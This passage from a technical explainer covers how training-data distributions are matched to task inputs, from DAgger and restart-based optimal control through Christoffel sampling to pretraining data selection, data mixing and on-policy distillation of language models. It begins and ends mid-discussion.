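$$\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\ell_i(\hat\pi_i)\;\le\;\min_\pi\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\ell_i(\pi)+\gamma_N$$

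The left side is the average loss of the policies on their own states, and at least one policy does no worse than this average. The right side is the loss of the best single policy on all the collected states, plus the *regret* $\gamma_N$, which goes to zero as the number of rounds grows. The regret shrinks because each new round makes up a smaller share of the data. The hundredth round adds only 1%, so the policy hardly changes, and a policy that suits the old states also does nearly as well as possible on the new ones. With unlimited runs in each round, the number of rounds needed is roughly proportional to $uH$.

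The proof requires a strongly convex loss (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point), which neural networks don't have. It also gives a useful guarantee only if some policy in the family can imitate the expert on the states from all the rounds together. A small model may be unable to do this, because states from the first, inaccurate policies stay in the data and take up capacity, although the final policy may never visit them.

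Ross and colleagues trained policies to steer a car in the racing game Super Tux Kart, where the expert was a human, and to play Super Mario Bros., where the expert was a planning program. DAgger did better than earlier methods on both. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) describes Data as Demonstrator, which extends DAgger to models that predict many steps ahead and uses the recorded trajectory in place of the expert. Developers of language models use a similar idea in on-policy distillation.

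### Restarting the expert where the controller drifts

DAgger suits an expert that can label any single state quickly. In optimal control, the expert is often a program that must compute a whole path from a state to the end of the task. Each call is slow, but it yields correct actions all along the path. Zhang and colleagues' method for controllers such as the quadrotor's takes advantage of this.

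The quadrotor's state has 12 coordinates, covering its position, orientation and velocities, and the controller sets the total thrust and three torques. A landing takes 16 units of time. Zhang and colleagues first computed optimal paths from 500 random starting states and trained a network with two hidden layers of 128 neurons on them. They ran this network from the same starting states but stopped at time 10, about when its paths began to drift from the optimal ones. They then computed new optimal paths to the landing point from the 500 states the network had reached, replaced the training data after time 10 with these paths, and trained a new network from scratch. They repeated the procedure with a stop at time 14.

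The first network's landings cost 16.4 times the optimum on average, even with every ratio above 20 counted as 20. The second network's ratio was 3.7 and the third's 1.17. Part of this improvement comes from having more data, since the method called the solver 1,500 times in all and the first network used only 500 paths. A fairer comparison gives 1,500 optimal paths to every method:

| How the paths were chosen | Average cost relative to the optimum |
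|---|---|
| Random starting states | 2.15 |
| Starting states where the current controller's cost is high | 1.94 |
| Starting states that need strong control | 1.75 |
| Starting states where the controller is far from optimal | 1.45 |
| Restarts from the states the controller reaches | 1.17 |

The three methods in the middle search for difficult starting points but train only on optimal paths, so they provide no data on how to recover from drift. The fourth also used extra solver calls to choose its starting points. Restarting took less solver time as well, because later restarts leave shorter paths to solve. Zhang and colleagues report solver times that put their 1,500 paths at a little over half the time of 1,500 full ones.

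The timing of the restart matters. A single restart at time 14 reduced the ratio to 1.36, while one at time 4 left it above 14. Zhang and colleagues recommend plotting the distance between the training states and the states the controller reaches, and restarting where this distance begins to climb quickly.

In their second test, a robot arm with seven joints had to reach a target position in 0.8 seconds. With ordinary training, tripling the data from 300 to 900 optimal paths from the same source barely lowered the cost ratio, from 1.92 to 1.89 (ratios above 2 were counted as 2). With restarts, the final ratio was between 1.07 and 1.15, depending on when they took place.

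A small theoretical example shows why restarting works. A controller moves a point along a line for a time $T$, paying for its effort and for the final distance from zero. The solver that supplies the training paths makes a small error on each path, with mean $\epsilon m$ and variance $\epsilon^2\sigma^2$, and it can be called $NT$ times. The expected extra cost is

$$(T^2+1)\Big(m^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{NT}\Big)\epsilon^2\quad\text{with ordinary training,}\qquad\text{at most}\quad 3\Big(m^2+\frac{\sigma^2}{N}\Big)\epsilon^2\quad\text{with restarts.}$$

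In ordinary training, the controller learns the solver's average error, and the effect of that error builds up over the whole run. Each restart gives the controller a path that starts from the drifted state and corrects the drift so far, so the second expression doesn't grow with $T$. For $T=30$, $N=100$, $m=0.1$, $\sigma=1$ and $\epsilon=0.1$, the extra cost is 0.093 with ordinary training and at most 0.0006 with restarts. For comparison, the optimal cost from a starting distance of 1 is about 0.0011.

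Zhang and colleagues also prove that one round of DAgger leaves an extra cost of at least 0.0235 in this example, and that its cost still grows with $T^2$. This doesn't contradict the linear bound, which limits the cost of each step to 1 and measures mistakes against the expert's labels, whereas here the labels themselves are slightly wrong. DAgger collects states from the entire run of the first controller. By the later part of a run, a bad controller may be in states that no good controller would visit. In separate tests on the quadrotor and the arm, this mattered only when the problem was hard or the first controller was poor:

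| Task | Restarts | DAgger |
|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor, 500 initial paths | 1.09 | 1.07 |
| Quadrotor, 300 initial paths | 1.29 | 1.41 |
| Arm, short movement | 1.07 | 1.05 |
| Arm, longer movement | 1.36 | 1.85 |

On the longer movement, another round of DAgger raised the ratio to 1.93, even though the network then had 1,000 paths to learn from. So adding data from a model's own runs can make the model worse if those runs are bad enough.

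### Choosing which atoms to calculate

Zhang and colleagues describe their method as an *exploration–labelling–training* algorithm, which runs the current model, finds states that need labels, labels them, and trains again. Researchers in molecular simulation use the same loop to build interatomic potentials. Their labels come from density functional theory, and a simulation visits far too many configurations to label them all.

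*Active Learning of Uniformly Accurate Interatomic Potentials for Materials Simulation* (2019), by Linfeng Zhang, Lin and colleagues, introduced DP-GEN, a method for choosing which atomic configurations to label. DP-GEN trains several networks on the same data from different random starting parameters, runs a simulation with one of them, and compares the forces they all predict at each configuration. If the predictions are close, the configuration needs no label. If they differ moderately, the configuration becomes a candidate for a reference calculation. If they differ wildly, DP-GEN discards the configuration, because the simulation has probably reached an arrangement of atoms that doesn't occur in nature. Zhang and colleagues tested the method on aluminium, magnesium and their alloys.

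Disagreement is a useful signal because it needs no labels, but it misses errors that all the networks share. Such errors are likely if every network learned from the same unbalanced data. For example, the three potentials that Deng and colleagues tested underestimated forces as well as energy barriers. The predicted energy surface curved too gently, so the forces pulling displaced atoms back towards a minimum were too weak. Networks with this fault could agree closely with each other while all underestimating the forces.

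An error that has the same direction everywhere is easy to correct. Deng and colleagues report that *fine-tuning*, a short period of further training, was effective against this softening even with a single additional configuration. For example, if a potential's forces were 20% too small in every configuration, one reference calculation would be enough to find the missing factor. Correcting errors that vary between configurations requires data from each region, such as the reaction paths that Schreiner and colleagues sampled.

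Jiang and colleagues addressed this harder problem in 2026, because data from around the lowest-energy paths had not been enough for hydrogen combustion. They propose collecting training data with *metadynamics*, a simulation method that pushes atoms over energy barriers by adding an energy penalty to arrangements they have already visited. This produces examples of a reaction without having to wait for a rare event, as an ordinary simulation does. The atoms are also moving, so their configurations are closer to those the potential will be used on than configurations calculated along the lowest-energy path.

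### Is the task distribution the best one to sample?

All these methods are meant to bring the training inputs closer to the task's inputs. But if labels are scarce, an exact match isn't necessarily best, even when the developer knows the task distribution perfectly.

Suppose the task's inputs are uniform between −1 and 1, the true function is a straight line, and each label has independent noise of variance $\sigma^2$. A developer fits a line to $m$ labelled points placed symmetrically around zero. The average squared error on the task is

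$$\frac{\sigma^2}{m}\left(1+\frac{1/3}{\mathbb{E}_\rho[x^2]}\right)$$

where $1/3$ is the average of $x^2$ on the task. Sampling from the task distribution gives $2\sigma^2/m$. Putting half the points at each end gives $\tfrac43\sigma^2/m$, a third less, because distant points determine the slope more precisely.

This design is risky if the true function isn't a line. For the function $-|x|$, labels taken only at −1 and 1 produce a constant fit of −1, with an average squared error of 1/3, while the best line has an error of 1/12. Weighting can't correct this, because the design has no data between the two ends.

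Adcock (2024), in *Optimal sampling for least-squares approximation*, reviews a method that avoids the problem. It applies to any family of functions that are linear in $n$ coefficients, such as polynomials. Let $\phi_1,\dots,\phi_n$ be functions that span the family, each with an average square of 1 on the task and every pair uncorrelated, in the sense that their product averages zero. The *Christoffel function* is

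$$K(x)=\sum_{i=1}^n\phi_i(x)^2$$

It equals the largest squared value that a member of the family can have at $x$ if its average square on the task is 1. Where $K$ is large, a model can be badly wrong at $x$ while its average error remains small, so the fit needs more data there. *Christoffel sampling* draws inputs with density $\rho(x)=\nu(x)K(x)/n$, where $\nu$ is the task distribution, and weights each example's loss by the density ratio

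$$w(x)=\frac{\nu(x)}{\rho(x)}=\frac{n}{K(x)}$$

These weights remove the bias from the mismatched sampling measure, so the fit still converges to the best model for the task. Unlike in the earlier use of importance weighting, the developer chooses the mismatched measure here, because it gives a stable fit from fewer labels.

When fitting straight lines on a uniform task, $K(x)=1+3x^2$, so examples are sampled four times as densely at the ends as in the middle. For polynomials with ten coefficients, $K$ is 100 at the ends and about 6 in the middle. Christoffel sampling therefore collects ten times as many examples near the ends as uniform sampling would, and gives each a weight of 0.1.

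Adcock aims for an error within a constant factor of the smallest that any member of the family could have. Christoffel sampling achieves this with a number of examples proportional to $n\log n$, where $n$ is the number of coefficients. Sampling from the task distribution can need many more, with no general upper limit. For polynomials with a uniform task distribution on an interval, it needs about $n^2\log n$ examples, because the fit is unstable until some examples lie very close to each end. With 100 coefficients, that is about 100 times as many as Christoffel sampling needs.

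The main practical difficulty is drawing samples from the Christoffel density. If the inputs fill an irregular region, there may be no known formula for the functions $\phi_i$. *Optimal sampling and Christoffel functions on general domains* (2020) gives methods that keep the number of labels nearly optimal in such cases, provided the developer has an upper limit on the size of $K$. *Refinement-based Christoffel sampling for least squares approximation in non-orthogonal bases* (2025) starts from functions that may be strongly correlated and again needs on the order of $n\log n$ labels.

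$K$ depends only on the task distribution and the model family, so a developer can compute it before collecting any labels. Adcock also extends the theory to nonlinear families, where a generalised Christoffel function still determines how many examples are enough.

### When the true function affects the choice

Partial knowledge of the true function can also change where the developer should collect data. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Kernel Regression* (Canatar, Bordelon and Pehlevan, 2021) derives a formula for the expected error of kernel regression when the training and test inputs follow different distributions. The derivation uses the replica method from statistical physics, which isn't mathematically rigorous, but the formula agreed closely with the paper's simulations.

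They write the true function as a sum of simpler functions $\phi_k$ that depend on the kernel and the training distribution. The expected fit to $P$ examples contains each one multiplied by

$$\frac{P\eta_k}{P\eta_k+\kappa}$$

where $\eta_k$ measures how easily the kernel learns that component, and $\kappa$ is a number determined by the other quantities in the problem. With $P=100$ and $\kappa=1$, for example, the fit contains 91% of a component with $\eta_k=0.1$, but only 9% of one with $\eta_k=0.001$. An *overlap matrix* then records how large these components are, and how they combine, on the test inputs. If the test inputs lie where the poorly learned components are small, the error is lower than it would be on inputs from the training distribution.

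Canatar and colleagues demonstrated this with 1,000 images of handwritten eights and nines. They kept the training distribution fixed and used the formula to find test distributions that lowered or raised the error. The errors of neural networks with 2,000 units per layer followed the predictions. The test distributions that lowered the error did so by making the test easier, but a developer usually has a fixed task and can change only the training data. They give a second procedure for that case.

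A small example shows that mismatched training data can help on a fixed task too. Suppose the task draws half its inputs from region A, where the correct output is 0, and half from region B, where it is 10. The model learns one number for each region, with a penalty that pulls both numbers towards zero, so that $k$ noise-free examples from B give a prediction of $10k/(k+5)$. The developer can buy ten labels:

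| Labels from A | Labels from B | Prediction in A | Prediction in B | Average squared error on the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 12.5 |
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 6.7 | 5.6 |

Labels from A are wasted because the model predicts 0 there anyway. But the developer can't know this without knowing the outputs in A. Canatar and colleagues' procedure has the same limitation, since it uses the true outputs to calculate the best training distribution.

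A simpler rule is to collect more data where the function is steep. Novello, Poëtte and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Local Variation in Data*, support it with an error bound for functions of one variable. If each training point represents a small interval of width $h_i$, the main part of the bound is

$$\sum_i\big(|f'(x_i)|+K_\theta\big)^2\,\frac{h_i^3}{4}$$

where $f'$ is the slope of the true function and $K_\theta$ limits the slope of the network. For a fixed number of points, this sum is smallest when the spacing is proportional to the term in brackets raised to the power −2/3. Where the bracket is eight times larger, the points should be four times closer together.

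Novello and colleagues tested the rule with a network of eight neurons. Adding points where the function's first and second derivatives are large, rather than uniformly chosen points, reduced the root-mean-square error from 0.0145 to 0.0113 on a function with a narrow peak and from 0.139 to 0.095 on one with a steep step. The 95% confidence intervals overlap in both cases, so this is only modest evidence. The method needs derivatives of the true function. When these aren't available, Novello and colleagues estimate steepness from how much the labels of neighbouring examples differ.

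### Searching for a training distribution

Guerra, Nelsen and Yang (2025), in *Learning Where to Learn*, treat the training distribution as something to optimise. They want a model that is accurate on average over several task distributions, and start from a bound on how much a shift can increase the error. It uses the *Wasserstein distance* $W_1(\rho,\nu)$, the smallest average distance over which one would have to move probability to turn $\rho$ into $\nu$. If $L_\theta$ and $L_*$ are *Lipschitz constants*, which limit how steep the model and the true function can be, then

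$$\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\nu}\|f_\theta(x)-f^*(x)\|\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{x\sim\rho}\|f_\theta(x)-f^*(x)\|+(L_\theta+L_*)\,W_1(\rho,\nu)$$

This is because the error can't change by more than $(L_\theta+L_*)d$ between two inputs a distance $d$ apart. This bound stays finite even if the training data and the task don't overlap at all, unlike a bound based on the density ratio.

The bound can be loose, however. In the bent-line problem with $a=1$, if training inputs are uniform between −1 and 1 and task inputs are uniform between 0 and 1, then $W_1$ is 0.5. The bound is 0.25 + 1 × 0.5 = 0.75 for the constant −1/2, and 0.5 + 2 × 0.5 = 1.5 for the line $-x$, which has no error on this task. A developer who chose the model with the lower bound would therefore pick the constant, even though the line is better on the task.

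Guerra and colleagues propose two algorithms. In the first, an inner optimisation trains a model on the current distribution, and an outer optimisation adjusts the distribution's parameters, such as its spread in each direction, to reduce the error on the tasks. They derive the exact gradient for the outer step, but only for kernel methods and other models that are linear in their parameters.

The second algorithm also works for neural networks. It minimises a squared-error version of the bound by alternating between two steps:

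1. Train the model on the current distribution.
2. Hold the model fixed, and choose the distribution that minimises the sum of the model's error on it and a penalty for its distance from the tasks.

Neither step can increase the bound, and in practice the alternation often settled within a few rounds. The distance penalty in the second step keeps the training data relevant to the tasks. Without it, the step would move the data towards inputs where the model is already accurate, which would make the training error small without teaching the model anything.

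Guerra and colleagues tested the first algorithm on standard test functions, with ten Gaussian task distributions and 16,384 training examples. They started with a standard Gaussian training distribution and optimised its covariance. On a five-dimensional Friedman function, this reduced the relative error from 0.754 to 0.144 (predicting zero everywhere would score 1). The baseline was the standard Gaussian, not a mixture of the ten task distributions, so this result doesn't show that the optimised distribution is better than sampling from the tasks themselves. After optimisation, the error still varied from 0.016 on one function to 0.872 on another.

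The search also ran for 1,000 steps, and its gradient needs values of the true function. Once Guerra and colleagues counted these evaluations, they described the gains on the five-dimensional function as "more modest". A developer who needs only one surrogate might do nearly as well by using the same number of evaluations to label ordinary training data. The search makes more sense if many later models can reuse the distribution it finds.

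They tried the second algorithm on two problems in which both the input and the output are functions. In the first, the model predicts the voltage on the boundary of an object from the current flowing through it. In the second, it predicts the pressure of a fluid in porous rock from the rock's permeability. The average error on the tasks fell over ten rounds in the first problem, and the predictions became more accurate over eight rounds in the second. So far the method has used only simple distributions with a few parameters.

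### When the task isn't known in advance

Developers of general-purpose models often don't know the task distribution when they collect training data. This is usual for *in-context learning*, in which a model learns a new task from a few examples in its input, without changing its parameters. The model's training data contain many tasks, and the developer has to choose how much data from unusual tasks to include.

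*How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?* (Azizian and Hasan, 2026) describes each task by a vector of numbers, such as the average level of a random process and how fast the process returns to it. It compares *light-tailed* distributions over tasks, like the Gaussian, where extreme values are very rare, with *heavy-tailed* ones, where they are less rare. A standard Gaussian gives a value more than 5 from zero about once in 1.7 million draws, while a Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, a common heavy-tailed choice, gives one about once in 65.

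Heavy tails help the model identify the right task from the examples in its input, especially if the new task is unlike most of the training tasks. But they also make it harder to learn from a limited number of tasks, because a few extreme ones can strongly influence the training average. Azizian and Hasan give two bounds on the error from having limited training tasks. The first shrinks like $1/\sqrt N$ for $N$ tasks, but applies only if the tails are light enough. With 1,000 tasks and a 1% chance of failure, the distribution must have at least 12 finite moments (averages of powers of the task's size), but the Student distribution above has only two.

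Azizian and Hasan report that experiments on random processes, including some with long memory, supported the predicted trade-off. A developer with few training tasks therefore has reason to concentrate them on common cases, while one with many can include more unusual tasks that a user might bring.

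## How are language models trained on the inputs they will meet?

A language model acquires most of its abilities in *pretraining*, when it learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of documents, mainly from the web. People then ask it to answer exam questions, write programs or summarise contracts, and few web pages resemble those tasks. Developers can reduce this mismatch by choosing which documents the model trains on. Another mismatch arises because the model continues text by other authors in pretraining but must continue its own text in use, including any mistakes.

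### Choosing documents by their density ratio

A web crawl usually contains more text than a developer can afford to train on, so the developer has to leave some of it out anyway. In 2023, Sang Michael Xie and colleagues used importance weighting to decide which documents to keep. Their method, DSIR (data selection with importance resampling), compares the crawl with a smaller sample of text that resembles the intended use:

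1. Count the words and pairs of neighbouring words in each document.
2. Fit a simple probability model to the counts in the target sample and another to the counts in the crawl. Both models treat the words as independent draws.
3. Divide each document's probability under the target model by its probability under the crawl model, which gives an estimated density ratio.
4. Draw documents from the crawl without replacement, favouring those with high ratios, and train on them with equal weights.

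Suppose the word "theorem" is 20 times as common in the target sample as in the crawl. Each occurrence multiplies a document's ratio by 20, so three occurrences multiply it by 8,000. The ratio is a product over all the words in a document, so it becomes very large or very small for long documents, as the weights do for long simulated runs. Weighting the crawl by this ratio would leave a very small effective sample size. Drawing documents without replacement prevents a few of them from filling the training set, but the selected text then follows the target distribution only roughly.

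Long training can cancel the effect of weighting the loss, but not the effect of selecting documents, because the rejected documents never enter training.

### Matching web pages to benchmark questions

Word counts are a crude guide to what a document is about. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) introduces a method that compares meanings instead, called benchmark-targeted ranking (BETR). The targets are questions from *benchmarks*, the standard tests that developers use to compare models. BETR works as follows:

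1. A neural network converts more than 14,000 benchmark questions and 10 million sampled web documents into lists of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists.
2. For each question, the program ranks the documents by similarity. A document's score is the best rank it achieves for any question.
3. A small, fast classifier learns to recognise the top 10% of these documents.
4. The classifier scores the whole crawl, and the developer keeps the best documents, by default a tenth of the text.

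A document reached the top 10% only if it was among the roughly 200 closest to some question, out of 10 million. Even these documents had a similarity to the questions of only about 0.5, where 1 is a perfect match. The web contains little text that resembles a benchmark, so selection can bring the distribution of training data closer to that of the task inputs but can't make the two equal.

The researchers trained over 500 models of different sizes to compare BETR with DCLM-Baseline, a strong existing selection from the same crawl. Models trained on DCLM-Baseline needed about 2.1 times as much computation as BETR models to reach the same accuracy on ten benchmarks, and models trained on the unfiltered crawl needed 4.7 times as much. The target questions came from the benchmarks' training sets, and the researchers removed web text that overlapped with the test questions, so memorised answers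 are unlikely to explain the gain.

Models trained towards these ten benchmarks did best on them but lost some of their broader abilities. Models trained towards 39 other benchmarks still matched or beat the baselines on the original ten, which had not influenced the selection. A wide range of targets therefore seems safer than a narrow one for a general-purpose model.

Larger training runs did best with less filtering. The best choice was to keep only the top 3% of the text with $10^{20}$ arithmetic operations, and 30% with $10^{23}$. The figure for $10^{23}$ is presumably an extrapolation, since the main experiments went up to $10^{22}$. One likely reason for the trend is that a larger model can fit more kinds of text at once, so it gains less from a narrow selection and loses more from the missing variety.

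### Setting the mixture with small models

Developers also decide how much text to take from each source, such as encyclopedias, program code and web forums. In *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining*, Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026) write the training distribution as

$$P_k=\sum_{i=1}^n k_i\,P_i,\qquad k_i\ge0,\quad \sum_i k_i=1$$

where $P_i$ is the distribution of text in source $i$ and $k_i$ is its share of the mixture. If $\theta(k)$ is the model that results from training on this mixture, the best mixture is the one that minimises the validation loss $L_{\mathrm{val}}(\theta(k))$. The difficulty is that finding $\theta(k)$ for a single mixture takes a complete pretraining run.

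The methods that need the least compute use a fixed rule. *Temperature sampling*, for example, raises each source's share of the data to the power $1/T$ and rescales the results to add up to 1, much as a developer can flatten importance weights. The multilingual model mT5 used $T=3.33$. At that temperature, if one language had 1% of the text and another had 99%, the first would get about 20% of the training.

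Other methods experiment on *proxy models*, which are much smaller than the model the developer wants. Chen and colleagues point out that optimising a data mixture on a proxy and then transferring it to the larger model assumes that mixtures rank much the same at both sizes.

One proxy method, RegMix, trains 512 tiny models, each on a different data mixture, and records their final validation losses. It then fits a regression that predicts the loss from the mixture, searches for the mixture with the lowest predicted loss, and trains the large model on that mixture. *REGMIX-D* (Zhao, Miao and colleagues, 2026) extends this method to mixtures that change during training. Its regression takes the current training step, the mixture and the current loss, and predicts the loss a little later. At five points during training, the method switches to the mixture with the lowest predicted loss. An offline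 version plans all the switches in advance by feeding the regression's predictions back into it, while an online version uses losses measured on the large model.

Zhao and colleagues tested the methods with proxies of 1 million parameters and a target model of 1 billion, trained on 25 billion tokens from 17 sources. They also included DoReMi, an older method that gives more weight to sources where a proxy's loss is well above a reference model's. The table shows average scores over 13 tasks.

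| Mixture | Average score |
|---|---|
| Chosen by people | 44.80 |
| DoReMi | 47.10 |
| RegMix, 512 proxies | 47.41 |
| RegMix-D offline, 128 proxies | 47.93 |
| RegMix-D online, 128 proxies | 48.15 |
| RegMix-D offline, 512 proxies | 48.09 |
| RegMix-D online, 512 proxies | 48.44 |

Changing the mixture during training added about one point to RegMix's score, compared with the 2.6 points RegMix gained over the mixture chosen by people. The gain doesn't seem to depend on careful tuning, because all 26 variants Zhao and colleagues tried beat RegMix.

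The online version probably did better because the offline version has its own mismatch between training data and inputs. Each proxy trained on a single mixture from start to finish, so the regression has no examples of a model switching mixtures partway through training. The offline version also uses its own predictions as inputs, so its errors can accumulate as they do in a simulator. Both versions minimise the loss on a single source of web pages, so the results don't show how to set a mixture for several tasks at once.

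### Why small mixture experiments can mislead

Good text is often scarce, so a long training run has to repeat it many times. Suppose a developer has 100 million tokens of good text and plans to train on 8 billion tokens. If half of those come from the good text, the run will repeat it 40 times. A trial run with the same mixture but one sixteenth of the length will repeat it only 2.5 times. Muennighoff and colleagues found that up to about four repetitions are as useful as new text, and that further ones are less and less useful. The trial therefore makes a large share of good text look better than it will be in the full run.

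Zhou, Alazraki and colleagues (2026), in *Repetition Mismatch*, correct this by shrinking the good text along with the run. If $T$ is the length of the full run in tokens, $h$ is the share of good text and $n$ is the number of good tokens available, a trial with $1/S$ of the tokens and $1/S$ of the good text repeats it

$$\frac{(T/S)\,h}{n/S}=\frac{T\,h}{n}$$

times, exactly as in the full run. In the example, the trial would use only 6.25 million of the good tokens and repeat them 40 times.

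Zhou and colleagues tested this on mixtures of web text and WikiText, a set of 117 million tokens from high-quality Wikipedia articles. They measured each model's loss on held-out WikiText. For trials that used about one sixteenth of the tokens, the table shows how much the web text's share differed between the best trial mixture and the best full-length mixture.

| Model parameters | Error of ordinary trials | Error with matched repetition |
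|---|---|---|
| 30 million | 0.25 | 0.55 |
| 124 million | 0.65 | 0.20 |
| 345 million | 0.75 | 0.10 |
| 757 million | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| 1.17 billion | 0.85 | 0.10 |

For the largest model, the ordinary trials suggested a mixture with at least 85% WikiText, but the full run did best with at most 15%, even though the task was to predict WikiText. A mixture closer to the task would have repeated the same few articles too often.

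Matching the repetition made the prediction worse for the smallest model. For the largest, a developer could also get an error of 0.09 by running ordinary trials at two lengths and drawing a straight line through the results. The two lengths add up to 19% of the full run, compared with about 6% for a single length with matched repetition. Matching therefore mainly saves computation.

### Continuing one's own text

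As a language model writes, its input at each step is the *prefix*, which is the user's prompt plus everything the model has written so far. The prefixes in the training data come from other writers, however well the documents are selected. *Exposure bias* is the extra error that results when the model continues text it wrote itself.

Wang, Lv Kacuila and colleagues (2026), in *The Bridge-Garden Dilemma in LLM Distillation*, give an exact definition for *distillation*, in which a student model learns to imitate a teacher model, usually a larger one. Let $D_\theta(s)$ be the divergence between the teacher's and the student's probabilities for the next token after the prefix $s$. If $d_T$ is the distribution of prefixes that the teacher writes and $d_\theta$ is the distribution that the student writes, then

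$$\text{exposure bias}=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_\theta}[D_\theta(s)]-\mathbb{E}_{s\sim d_T}[D_\theta(s)]$$

Exposure bias is the task risk minus the training risk, where the task distribution consists of the student's own prefixes. For example, if the average divergence is 0.10 on the teacher's text and 0.25 on the student's, the exposure bias is 0.15.

The simplest form of distillation is *supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) on answers the teacher wrote. This is behaviour cloning, so the student learns little about how to continue after a mistake the teacher never makes.

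### On-policy distillation

*On-policy distillation* applies the idea behind DAgger to language models by using the teacher's guidance on text that the student generated. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) describes two early methods, MiniLLM and GKD. In GKD (Agarwal et al., 2024), the developer chooses what fraction of the training answers the student generates and how to measure the student's divergence from the teacher.

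The AI company Thinking Machines described a simple version in 2025. In Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, each round has four steps:

1. The student writes answers to a set of prompts.
2. The teacher processes each answer and computes the probability that it would have given to each of the student's tokens.
3. The program subtracts the logarithm of the teacher's probability from the logarithm of the student's, which gives a penalty for each token.
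4. The update lowers the probability of tokens with positive penalties and raises the probability of tokens with negative ones.

The next round uses new answers from the updated student. Song and Zheng note that having the teacher rescore old answers isn't a substitute, because their prefixes come from an earlier version of the student.

Write $\pi_\theta$ for the student's probabilities, $\pi_T$ for the teacher's, $x$ for a prompt and $y$ for the student's answer. The loss is

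$$\mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\sum_t\Big[\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})-\log\pi_T(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big]$$

where $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before token $t$. At a given prefix, the average of the term in brackets over the student's possible tokens is the *reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence*. It is zero when the two models give the same probabilities. It is large when the student often picks tokens that the teacher considers very unlikely.

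For example, suppose the prompt asks for 4 + 3 × 2, and the student writes "4 + 3 = 7, and 7 × 2 = 14". Three of its tokens might get these penalties:

| Token | Student's probability | Teacher's probability | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| "=" after "4 + 3" | 0.50 | 0.02 | 3.2 |
| "7" after "4 + 3 =" | 0.98 | 0.99 | −0.01 |
| "14" after "7 × 2 =" | 0.95 | 0.97 | −0.02 |

The large penalty falls on the equals sign, where the student started adding before it had multiplied. The wrong final answer gets almost no penalty, because 14 is the correct value of 7 × 2. If the student writes "×" in the other half of its attempts, and the teacher gives "×" a probability of 0.98, the penalty for "×" is −0.67. The divergence at this prefix is the average of 3.2 and −0.67, or about 1.27.

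Thinking Machines shows the same pattern in a real answer. The question was how many ice cubes remain in a frying pan. The right answer is zero because they melt, but the student treated it as ordinary arithmetic. The heaviest penalties fell on tokens that began mistaken lines of reasoning, and the wrong final answer received no penalty.

The update treats the prefixes as fixed, as Yin and Li's procedure does with its inputs, so it doesn't reward a token for leading to prefixes on which the student will do better. Thinking Machines tried taking later tokens into account but found no improvement.

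To test the method, Thinking Machines first trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 400,000 answers from another model, which brought it to 60% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. About 150 steps of on-policy distillation then raised the score to 70%. Thinking Machines estimates that reaching 70% by SFT alone would take about 2 million prompts and 9 to 30 times as much computation. The higher figure includes the computation needed to generate the teacher's answers. The estimate assumes that the trend seen up to 400,000 prompts would continue.

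The Qwen3 Technical Report compares on-policy distillation with reinforcement learning, which rewards a whole answer for being correct. Reinforcement learning raised a model's score on the same competition from 55.0% to 67.6%, using 17,920 hours of processor time. On-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in about a tenth of the time. The teacher's scores carry more information than a single reward because they indicate which tokens to change.

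### Models with very few bits per parameter

A model that can't match its teacher exactly is a harder test. *Quantization* stores a model's parameters in fewer bits to save memory. In *Train Where the Quantized Model Goes*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) compressed models from 16 bits per parameter to an average of 2.79 or 1.88. Rounding the parameters reduced accuracy to zero or almost zero on every test that required writing. Chen and colleagues then trained the compressed models to imitate full-precision teachers on fixed text, and then added on-policy distillation.

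After training on fixed text, three Qwen3 models recovered 86% of their original performance on short questions that required no writing. They recovered 56% on GSM8K, where a typical answer has about 130 tokens, and 27% on MATH-500, where it has about 410. More errors can accumulate in longer answers, but these benchmarks also differ in difficulty, so length may not explain the whole decline.

The answers themselves are better evidence. Many repeated the same words until they reached the length limit. The table shows results on MATH-500 for the smallest model at 2.79 bits.

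| Version | Correct | Ends in a loop | Reaches the length limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 27.2% | 12% | 27% |
| Compressed, trained on fixed text | 10.4% | 70% | 95% |
| Compressed, after on-policy distillation | 24.2% | 17% | 53% |

Across four models and both levels of compression, on-policy distillation raised the average share of original performance from 35% to 70% on MATH-500. On HumanEval, a programming test, the share rose from 66% to 91%.

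The on-policy stage also rewarded correct answers and working programs, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the teacher's scores. But longer training alone doesn't explain the gains. When Chen and colleagues trained the models for longer on fixed text, using the same material and number of steps, their reasoning improved much less.

### When the teacher's guidance is poor

A teacher's probabilities may be less reliable after a badly flawed prefix, because the teacher would seldom have produced such a prefix itself. *Backtracking When It Strays* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) calls this problem *reversed exposure bias*. As evidence, it reports that teachers consistently gave the students' tokens lower probabilities than the students did. This is weak evidence, because the average gap in log probability is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which can't be negative, so we would see such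 a gap even if the teacher's guidance were excellent.

The proposed remedy, MOTAB, checks each step of the student's reasoning against the teacher's probabilities. If a step scores below a threshold, the program goes back to the last acceptable step, and the teacher generates a correct continuation from there. The training text keeps the student's mistake and adds the correction after it, so the student can learn to recover. The method improved average reasoning performance by about 3%.

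Even an accurate penalty may give the student little information about what it should have written. Song and Zheng explain that lowering the score of one token raises the scores of the others in proportion to their current probabilities. In the arithmetic example, most of the increase goes to "×", which the student already writes half the time. If the student gave "×" a probability of one in a million, the student would receive almost no direct correction toward it.

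Xing, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Region On-Policy Distillation*, address this problem and the instability that very large penalties can cause. Their method uses the ordinary penalty with probability

$$\min\!\left(\frac{\pi_T}{\pi_\theta},\,1\right)$$

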